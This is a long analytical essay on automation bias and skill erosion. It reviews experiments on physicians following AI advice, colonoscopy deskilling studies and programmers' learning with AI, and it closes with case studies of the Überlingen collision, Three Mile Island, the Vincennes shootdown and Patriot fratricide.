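Even a physician who compared the recovery rates under the two labels had limited evidence. With 27 treated patients under one label and 17 under the other, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 15 percentage points, so similar rates don't rule out a real difference of about that size. Someone with good reason to trust the labels could sensibly keep believing there was a difference. Nobody had told the physicians whether the system had been tested. Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians may have been deferring reasonably, because they knew nothing about the disease.

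A rating of 67.6 for a useless drug is much harder to defend. In the second experiment, a typical physician saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, and both groups recovered at the same rate. Many physicians may have reported the percentage of treated patients who recovered and forgotten to subtract those who would have recovered anyway. That percentage was 70% in both experiments, and the physicians' ratings for the "highly sensitive" group were very close to 70.

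That mistake about cause and effect is common even without an AI. In 2025, Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern among members of the public, who weren't told that the labels came from an AI. In the new experiments, every physician was told that they did, so there is no comparison group. Physicians who considered the AI reliable, or who liked AI in general, followed the labels no more closely than the others. This again suggests that people give weight to an official-looking classification, whether a person or an AI made it.

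The experiments still give reason to doubt that doctors will learn a system's weaknesses by using it. If a program wrongly labels some patients as unlikely to benefit from a drug, and doctors therefore rarely give it to them, the hospital will have few cases that could prove the program wrong.

### Why planted errors can't show net harm

Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the cases, and Dratsch and colleagues planted them in nearly a third of the cases after the first ten. Planting many errors makes sense in a study of what people do when a system is wrong, because a program that erred once in 100 cases would require a very large experiment. But the average score then depends heavily on the error rate the researchers chose. If each wrong recommendation lowers a physician's score on that case by 28 points, errors in half of the cases lower her average by 14 points, and errors in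 a tenth lower it by 2.8.

The comparison also leaves out what she gains when the advice is right. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the system is wrong, *b* the benefit of right advice compared with no advice, and *h* the harm of wrong advice. The net effect of having the system is

(1 − *e*) × *b* − *e* × *h*,

and the system does more harm than good only if *e* is larger than *b* / (*b* + *h*).

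*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* describes a small experiment that measured both the benefit of correct AI advice and the harm of incorrect advice. Fifty general practitioners diagnosed skin conditions from pictures, then saw what they believed was an AI's opinion and could change their diagnoses. On everyday cases, correct opinions raised the share of right diagnoses from 73.6% to 86.8%, a gain of 13.2 points. Incorrect opinions, on a different set of cases, lowered it by 24 points. At those rates, the AI would lower overall accuracy only if it was wrong more than about 35% of the time.

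| Share of cases in which the AI is wrong | Change in right diagnoses per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| 5% | +11.3 |
| 20% | +5.8 |
| 35% | +0.2 |
| 50% | −5.4 |

AI would therefore appear to harm these doctors in an experiment where it was wrong 50% of the time and to help them a good deal in a clinic where it was wrong 5% of the time, even if they reacted to its advice in the same way. When choosing treatment, the doctors gained less from correct opinions on everyday cases (7.6 points) and lost more from incorrect ones (29 points), so the AI would do net harm if it was wrong more than about 21% of the time.

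The table relies on the assumption that people react to an error the same way however rare errors are, which is unlikely. A physician who catches one absurd recommendation will probably read the next one more carefully. One who has seen 200 good ones in a row may barely read the next, as Parasuraman and Manzey's account predicts. Studies that plant errors may therefore overstate how often people are misled in practice and understate how badly each error misleads them.

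Suppose, as an extreme case, that the general practitioners trusted the AI so much that they followed every wrong opinion, and in those cases lost all of the 73.6% of diagnoses they would otherwise have got right. The AI would then do net harm if it was wrong more than 15% of the time. At an error rate of 5%, they would still get about 9 more diagnoses right per 100 cases, although an unquestioned error could kill a patient.

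Qazi's trial had no group of unaided physicians, but an earlier trial in Pakistan allows a rough comparison. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that 58 AI-trained physicians completed a similar test in that trial. Those with only conventional references averaged 42.6%, and those who could also use a language model averaged 71.4%. In Qazi's trial, physicians whose advice contained planted errors in half of their cases averaged 73.3%, far above the unaided group in the earlier trial. Because the participants were different and the cases in Qazi's trial may have been easier, neither this comparison nor Qazi's trial alone shows whether physicians do better with the flawed advice than with none.

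An experiment led by Sarah Jabbour in 2023 compared clinicians' accuracy with and without AI predictions. Bihorac reports that 457 American clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure, and that they were 11.3 percentage points less accurate when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI than when they worked unaided. Wrong advice can therefore make clinicians less accurate than no advice. Whether a particular system lowers accuracy overall depends on how often it is wrong.

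### Experience, workload, time pressure and training

Experience seems to reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study resisted wrong ratings about twice as often as the others. Rosbach and colleagues grouped their specialists into four levels of experience and measured reliance on the AI on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each higher level, or 0.18 between specialists with less than 5 years in the field and those with more than 15. Only two specialists had less than 5 years, so the estimate for that group is unreliable. Experience also didn't stop the airline pilots, who were all professionals, from shutting down a healthy engine.

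An experienced specialist who ignores good advice as well as bad will also score low on this scale. The radiologists' results are more convincing because the experienced ones resisted wrong ratings without doing any worse when the ratings were right.

The general practitioners became 5.7 points more confident after seeing an incorrect opinion, even though their diagnoses got much worse. Among the pathology specialists, those who felt sure of their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, but those who felt sure while using it relied on it more. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that confidence may increase reliance. It is equally possible that people feel surer because they have moved their answers closer to the AI's.

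The evidence on workload is mixed. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency mostly where people had several tasks at once, which fits their view that attention is limited. But Lyell and colleagues found that medical students were no more prone to automation bias when they were interrupted or given more complex cases. Perhaps workload matters most when people have to keep watching a system, as in a cockpit, and less when they use software to approve one decision at a time.

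Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure by giving the specialists a 10-second countdown on half of the images. With the countdown, the weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the specialist's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Specialists gave up a right answer for a wrong one 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. In those cases, they missed the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points when rushed, compared with 19.4 otherwise. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with 19 cases on each side and very scattered results, the difference in error could easily be chance.

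Relying more on the AI under time pressure may also have been right. When the specialists worked alone, the countdown increased their average miss from 13.6 points to 15.3. Their average miss with the AI under the countdown was 12.2, smaller than when they worked alone with unlimited time. Rosbach and colleagues cite other research in which people relied on automation less when time was short, so the effect probably depends on the task. A doctor may find it quicker to accept a recommendation, or quicker not to read it. Time pressure in a hospital also usually comes from a long queue of cases, which a countdown doesn't imitate very well.

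Qazi's physicians weren't very rushed. They had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and physicians in the earlier Pakistani trial took about 10. They also knew language models make mistakes, because they had just taken a course that covered this.

Every physician in the trial had taken the course, as Bihorac points out, so nobody can tell whether they would have done worse without it. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points where these lost 14, or they might have lost 14 as well. To find out, researchers would have to train a random half of the physicians and give both halves the same planted errors. They would also need to check that the trained half still accepted good advice, since physicians taught to distrust everything would do well on a test made up only of errors.

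Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that practice doesn't cure complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, in beginners or in experts. Lyell's students had instructions to check every alert, and the flying students knew that their gauges were more reliable than their aid, but both groups often failed to act on this knowledge. This is a reason to change what people see when they decide. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this approach in a trial with 72 physicians with training in AI.

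## Whether relying on a system erodes skill

The veteran radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, who were the best at resisting wrong ratings, had presumably learned to read mammograms mostly without AI. Radiologists who start out with an AI rating on every image may never become as skilled.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described how automation can erode operators' skills in industrial plants. Engineers automate a plant partly because they think its operators are unreliable, but they still leave the operators whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, which often includes emergencies. Operators then have to handle the hardest cases without the practice they would have got from the easier work the machine now does.

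An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly, with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Timing gets worse with disuse, so after years of watching a system run the plant, a former expert may control it like a novice. If the readings then fluctuate, she can't easily tell whether the plant has a fault or she has misjudged her last correction. She also takes over only when something has gone wrong, when the job needs more skill than usual.

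Bainbridge thought knowledge would fade too, because people recall best what they use often. Even an operator who never has to take over needs that knowledge to monitor the system. When engineers have installed a computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, the operator has to use that same judgment to decide whether the computer is right, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task."

She also suspected that automated plants depended on skills their operators had learned before automation, which later operators couldn't be expected to have. Researchers have since looked for both experienced people losing skills and newcomers failing to learn them, which are different problems.

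### Airline pilots

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch and colleagues taught people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The participants still handled the controls well but had become much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of their position. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in pilots who flew regularly but left much of the work to computers. They put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and turned off different parts of the automation.

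The pilots still handled the aircraft fairly well. On the way to the airport, they strayed from their assigned speed on 4 of 48 occasions with the autopilot on and 7 of 48 without it or its steering guidance, a difference that chance could explain. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all these aids off. They had more trouble mixing manual and automatic control. After breaking off a landing, they missed their assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions when they steered by hand with some of the aids on, but on only 2 of 32 when they flew without the aids.

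The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight computer. None practised this, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. Almost all could still operate the beacon equipment, so their trouble seems to have been keeping track of where they were and what came next.

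Casner and colleagues also created instrument faults and secretly disabled the warnings that would normally report them. When the altimeter went wrong, all 16 pilots remarked on it, but five didn't check the other altimeters and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues think automation preserves these skills in pilots who use the spare time to follow the flight and erodes them in pilots who think about something else. But a pilot whose mind wanders easily might make more errors even if she had never used a flight computer.

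The study can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them before they began using automation. They may never have been good at diagnosing strange instrument readings. Those who said they practised this in training did no better than the others. The copilot in the simulator also had instructions not to point out mistakes, though a real copilot would point them out.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

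The best-known medical evidence does include a measurement from before doctors began using the system. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of her skill is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. AI can help by drawing a box on the screen around anything that looks like a growth.

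Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The clinics were in a trial that used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations from roughly the three months before the AI arrived with those on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded each clinic's first 100 examinations after the AI was introduced.

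| Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 28.4% (226 of 795) |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the extra growths they missed may have been mostly less dangerous. But advanced adenomas were so rare that a modest decline in their detection could have gone unnoticed.

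Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to depend on the AI and paid less attention without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when they had AI. But several other things changed when the AI was introduced.

The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and younger people have fewer adenomas. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas than women. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they divided patients only into those under 60 and those aged 60 or over, so the adjustment would miss a shift from patients aged 75 to patients aged 62.

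The clinics also became much busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. Doctors in a hurry might inspect the bowel less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long the inspections took. Patients from the waiting list may also have been less likely to have adenomas.

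The results with the AI on make these explanations more plausible. A meta-analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that AI raised detection by 8.1 points in 20 randomised trials. If the doctors and patients had stayed the same and the AI had helped by that much, detection with the AI on should have been about 36%. It was 25.3%, lower than before the AI arrived. Either this AI helped very little, or something was also reducing detection on the days it was on. The cause could have been heavy workload, healthier patients, or doctors who had stopped searching for themselves.

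About two-thirds of the overall drop in detection came from examinations by the five women. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. Detection also fell furthest at the clinics where it had been highest, perhaps because they had been unusually lucky in the first period. Such luck could explain why some clinics fell further than others, but it is a weaker explanation for the drop at all four.

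The researchers chose short periods to limit the effect of other changes over time, and argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. By the same reasoning, the doctors are unlikely to have lost in three months an ability they had built up over decades. If the AI caused the decline, a change in attention or effort is more plausible, and that might be much easier to reverse.

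In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors were putting their effort elsewhere. A doctor who expects the AI to point out growths might spend more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this shift safe if hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI is missing or wrong, for example by scheduling regular work without it. But if the doctors had moved their effort to something more useful, one would hope for better results with the AI on than before it arrived, at least in adenoma detection, and there was no such improvement in the study.

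In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two of his co-authors say they meant the study to suggest a hypothesis, not settle the question. A better test would introduce the AI at some clinics but not at similar ones over the same months. If detection fell equally in both groups, the AI would not be the cause.

### Studies that found no decline

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They compared detection rates over time in 2,356 patients examined with AI and 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived got better at detecting them without it, while the other doctors stayed about the same.

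Over three years, doctors may improve through practice. If they would have improved more without AI, the study would not reveal the loss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, notes that developers of the AI system co-authored the study and that it didn't include beginners. The editorial also says that the Polish decline occurred especially among less experienced doctors, which is misleading because all 19 doctors were highly experienced.

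The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that the Japanese doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it, and attributes this to AI distracting them with trivial growths. But an invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a tiny polyp, so perhaps more of the patients in the rooms without AI already had cancer. If so, comparing the two groups would be unsafe, but the trend within the unaided group would be less affected.

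In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform colonoscopies without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers measured the share of 5,013 examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

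| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths with AI. Their rate was still higher afterwards than at the start, but mainly because the three doctors with the lowest rates each did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The increase almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors. Because those three did so few examinations, the result for less experienced doctors is uncertain. The experienced doctors' rate changed little throughout. For them, the plausible range is from 24% lower odds of finding a growth to 12% higher odds, so a lasting loss is still possible, though a smaller one than the 31% drop in odds estimated in Poland.

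The three studies may all be right, because they measured different things. The Polish doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it entirely by the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using AI. The Japanese doctors also used AI in some rooms, but over three years, so a temporary dip at the start might not have shown up in the long-term trend. AI didn't increase the number of growths the experienced Norwegians found, so they may have relied on it too little to lose skill.

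### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a report for *Nature*, discusses the Polish study and an experiment in which software engineers failed to learn a new skill. It also describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

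In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report an experiment they ran for Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. They gave 52 programmers, more than half of whom had coded for at least seven years, two tasks using a code library they didn't know. Half had help from GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. Those who had used AI for the tasks averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and they hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster.

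Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. This fits the Dreyfus brothers' warning that aids can keep a trainee from reaching the next stage of skill. The researchers also watched recordings of how people had used the AI. Those who asked it about concepts, or made sure they understood its code, averaged between 65% and 86%, depending on their approach. Those who left the coding or the debugging to it averaged between 24% and 39%. The groups were small, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have learned more anyway.

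*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) gives the medical term "never-skilling" for what happens when trainees rely on AI from the start and never develop the skill. Because their performance never declines, a hospital can detect the problem only by comparing them with doctors who trained without AI. After a few years, there may be no such doctors left.

In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three doctors in Poland who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. In the first 1,000 unaided examinations each doctor performed after training, those who had learned with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also seem to have spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, although more than a third of the times were missing. Frequent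 alerts during training may have taught them to look carefully.

This is the opposite of never-skilling, and the doctors had trained with the same AI product that the clinics in Budzyń's study used. But the study included only six doctors, so a single unusually careful person in the AI group could account for much of the difference, however many patients the doctors saw. The researchers also didn't assign the doctors to the two kinds of training at random.

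How a system helps probably matters a great deal. A box around a growth shows a trainee where to look and leaves her to examine it, whereas a finished program gives a programmer no reason to write one. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, among 10,419 people on a competitive programming site. People whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this did not hold for those linked to teams for two major contests. The study suggests that contests that ban AI select people who use it to support their practice rather than replace it.

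A short session with AI can also make people perform worse at something they already know. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave adults about a dozen fraction problems, with or without an AI that could supply the answers. They then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups three more problems. In the first experiment, those who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others. But the researchers had excluded people who got too few of the earlier problems right, and the AI had helped some weak participants reach the minimum score.

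The researchers fixed this in a second experiment by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank, with AI users solving 71% of the final problems and the others 77%. The 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People are unlikely to forget how to subtract fractions in 15 minutes, so these participants had more likely stopped trying as hard. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, which made giving up easy. The Polish doctors may also have tried less hard on days without the boxes, though doctors have much better reasons to keep trying.

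*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why nobody yet knows how common never-skilling is. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. Companies' records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what those people could do unaided.

### If skill does decline

Some people conclude that deferring to a system destroys the skill needed to check it. In colonoscopy, the AI marks only the growths it detects, so the doctor has to spot any it misses. If she gets worse at finding growths unaided, she also gets worse at catching the AI's omissions while it is running. The hospital may not notice, because its figures will look good as long as the AI works well.

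Others think people can safely lose skills they no longer need. Surgeons do far fewer open operations now that they can remove a gallbladder through a few small cuts, and few patients would want them to go back. Emanuel and his co-authors go further and treat physicians' loss of skill as a reason to expect AI working alone to pull ahead, because a physician's review becomes less useful as her skill declines.

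Better results with AI would be a reason to accept the loss of unaided skill. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes a large analysis of American health records in which AI-assisted colonoscopy was associated with higher detection and nearly half the rate of cancers appearing between examinations. If AI caused that reduction, the benefit would outweigh losing a few points of unaided skill. But the analysis compared AI with earlier practice, so other changes may have contributed to the difference. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy prevents cancers or deaths.

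The surgical example is also less reassuring than it seems, because surgeons sometimes have to switch to open surgery partway through a keyhole operation, for instance when there is heavy bleeding. Like Bainbridge's operators, they still need the old skill but now use it less often and on harder cases.

The argument that declining skill strengthens the case for autonomous AI is partly right. Suppose an AI working alone would find adenomas in 30% of patients, and the rate for a clinic's doctors falls from 28% to 22%. The AI's lead has grown from 2 percentage points to 8, although the AI has not improved. The larger lead is a good reason for that clinic to prefer the AI now, but it gives a clinic whose doctors still find adenomas in 28% of patients no reason to let their skills decline.

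People who want to preserve skill often point to outages, which assumes that outages are common or serious enough to outweigh the system's benefits the rest of the time. Suppose unaided adenoma detection really does fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and AI adds the 8.1 points seen in trials, bringing it to 30.5%. A clinic would then find fewer adenomas than before only if the AI was unavailable for more than about a quarter of examinations. It could also postpone most colonoscopies until the AI was working again.

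Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and inexpensive to stop. Where people have to keep a process under control, as pilots do because they can't postpone a landing, she recommended regular practice. If a failure can become a disaster within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, even a well-practised operator is too slow. She thought such a plant needed a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build it without one if the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

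Unfamiliar cases are a stronger reason to preserve skill, because the system may fail without anyone realising. People who would let the skill lapse assume that the system will handle such cases at least as well as a practised person, or that a second system will catch its mistakes. Those who would preserve it assume that a practised person would notice the failure and respond correctly. In Casner's study, all 16 pilots remarked on the faulty altimeter but 12 still ended up at the wrong altitude, which shows that noticing isn't enough.

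Developers also need skilled people to correct the systems. When a hospital buys a new scanner or doctors encounter a new disease, specialists have to work out the right answers before a system can learn them. If those specialists learned from an earlier version of the system, they may repeat its mistakes.

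## Accidents in aviation, nuclear power and defence

After a serious accident, investigators can often use flight recorders or computer logs to compare what a system showed with what people believed and did. The stakes are higher than in experiments, and some accidents changed the rules on when people must defer to the system.

### The collision over Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Moscow and a Boeing cargo plane were flying towards the same point over southern Germany at 36,000 feet. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft without help from ground controllers. It first warns the pilots about traffic and, if the danger grows, issues an advisory, such as an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate their advisories so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

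BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the work of Germany's air accident investigators, gives the sequence to the second. These are the main events, counted back from the collision:

- **50 seconds:** TCAS warned both crews about traffic.
- **43 seconds:** The controller in Zurich told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly.
- **36 seconds:** As the Tupolev began to descend, its TCAS issued the advisory "climb, climb". The Boeing's TCAS issued "descend, descend", and its captain obeyed.
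- **33 seconds:** The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.
- **29 seconds:** The controller, who didn't know about the advisories, repeated his instruction.
- **13 seconds:** The Boeing's crew radioed that they were descending because of TCAS. The controller had turned to another aircraft and missed the message.
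- **8 seconds:** The Tupolev's TCAS called for a steeper climb, and the copilot spoke up again.

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

When the Tupolev's crew went against TCAS, they were following the air traffic controller rather than their own intuition. Their manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions. They had never practised with TCAS in a simulator, because their simulators didn't have it. The controller had also given his instruction before TCAS issued its advisory, and BFU thinks the crew would have followed TCAS if he hadn't.

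The controller was a poor source of advice that night. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice the company had allowed for years, so he was working alone at two workstations. Maintenance had disabled the visual alert that would have warned him of the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision. Another controller, in Karlsruhe, got an alert but couldn't reach him because the telephone lines were down.

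Even so, the controller's plan might have worked. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed about that far below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet. The aircraft would probably also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. This is a reason for a fixed rule about which to follow, regardless of which is more accurate. Each crew needs to know what the other will do, just as drivers need to know which side of the road others will use.

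### The rule that TCAS comes first

In January 2001, a similar conflict had led to a near-collision between two large aircraft over Japan, injuring passengers and crew. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), a paper from ICAO, the UN's air travel standards agency, notes that in both cases a controller contradicted an advisory and a crew manoeuvred against it. In October 2002, BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow advisories whatever the controller said. ICAO approved clearer procedures the following year.

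ICAO tells pilots to follow a TCAS advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Pilots may disobey an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground take precedence. A pilot who can see another aircraft still has to comply, because it may not be the one that triggered the advisory. FlightGlobal adds that a controller's radar updates more slowly than TCAS, which matters most when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

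Twenty years later, many pilots still didn't follow advisories correctly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined radar records of 1,176 advisories in the busiest part of European airspace. Eight seconds after an advisory, only 37.9% of crews had reached the required rate of climb or descent. By a fairer method, which allows for the time an aircraft needs to change direction, the figure was 55.0%, and another 31.4% were responding in the right direction but too weakly.

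Most of the failures were therefore not cases of crews overruling the system. When an advisory was to climb or descend, about 5% of crews moved the wrong way. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* reports that, in a separate survey of 3,800 pilots, 15% of advisories were not followed, most often because the pilots had the other aircraft in sight. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's commander had seen the Boeing, and a few seconds after the advisory the navigator predicted that the Boeing would pass beneath them.

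The aviation industry has tried to make advised manoeuvres easier to follow and to check compliance more often. Airbus offers a function that helps crews fly the manoeuvres. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add a measure of compliance in 2025 to the data it provides to participating airlines.

### Emergency cooling at Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure. It should have closed after a few seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed, when it meant only that the plant had sent the valve a signal to close.

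About two minutes later, emergency pumps started automatically and began replacing the lost water. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure. Their training had taught them to fear letting the tank fill completely, so within minutes they shut off one pump and cut the flow from the other by roughly nine-tenths. The level was rising because steam was forming in the reactor, which was losing water. The operators didn't close a backup valve for more than two hours. By then the core had suffered severe damage, and about half of it melted.

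The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that it would have been a minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The accident is therefore the clearest case of people doing harm by overruling a correct automatic response. But the operators were relying on the plant's instruments too. The water level reading was correct, but other readings contradicted the explanation it seemed to support. The pressure was falling, and the pipe beyond the stuck valve was hot. But the operators were used to a hot pipe, because the valve had been leaking for some time before the accident.

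One operator later testified that they closed the backup valve at the suggestion of a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift. To counter tunnel vision, the Dreyfus brothers advised consulting someone who sees the case differently. A newcomer is better placed to do that because they haven't spent two hours explaining away the evidence.

### The airliner that the crew thought was diving

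On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighter jets also used. The ship's Aegis system tracked the airliner correctly throughout. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the system's data, taken from the ship's tapes, with what the crew reported.

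1. Under standing orders, the crew treated the aircraft as a possible enemy because it came from Iran.
2. An operator checked its identification signal while his equipment was still set to the distance of the airport. He picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, perhaps from a military aircraft on the ground, and announced an F-14. The code never appeared again.
3. The airliner kept approaching and didn't answer repeated radio warnings.
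4. When it was less than 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending and gaining speed. His own screen would have shown it climbing.
5. The captain's adviser on air defence passed this on without looking at the screen in front of him.
6. The captain fired. The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, still climbing in its assigned corridor, and killed all 290 people on board.

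The crew thought they had recognised an attack, much as a fire commander recognises a type of fire, and didn't see themselves as overruling the system. The petty officer seems to have heard or seen what he expected, which the investigation calls "scenario fulfillment". Stress and fatigue probably made it worse. The adviser later said he had worked with these people before and had no reason to doubt them.

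The large screen the captain used couldn't show altitude as it changed. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that he asked about the airliner by its original tracking number, which the computer had since given to an American jet elsewhere. He was told that the aircraft was descending, which was true of the jet but not the airliner. The system's measurements were sound, but the system was dangerously easy to misread.

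Two senior commanders disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. General George Crist, who ran US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it was probably not decisive, because an attacker could also have struck from that height and the captain had less than five minutes to decide. If the chairman was right, reading the altitude correctly might not have saved the airliner.

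The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, saw the aircraft climbing steadily on his radar, detected no electronic signals typical of an F-14, and correctly concluded that it was a civilian airliner. Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending* reports that a second frigate's radar also showed the airliner either level or climbing. The captain of the Sides didn't tell the Vincennes, because he assumed that its more advanced radar gave its crew a better picture. He was right about the radar, but he treated its quality as a guarantee of the crew's judgment.

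The disaster was one of the worst failures by experts, but it also helped start a research field better known for admiring them. Kahneman and Klein report that the Navy responded by funding a programme on decisions under stress, and that the field, which Klein helped to found, took shape at a meeting the following year.

### Patriot missiles and a false alarm

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, after mistaking it for a missile homing in on the battery's radar. Both of the jet's crew died. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms, and some of their communications equipment hadn't arrived, so they lacked a wider picture of what was in the air. The investigators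 thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. Ten days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later explained why so much deference was a poor fit for this war. Designers had expected heavy missile attacks that would leave operators no time to examine each target, so they made the system largely automatic and trained crews to trust it. In Iraq, Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on only 1 in 10,000 sorties, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. That error rate would be tolerable during a mass attack, but it is much too high when almost everything in the sky is friendly.

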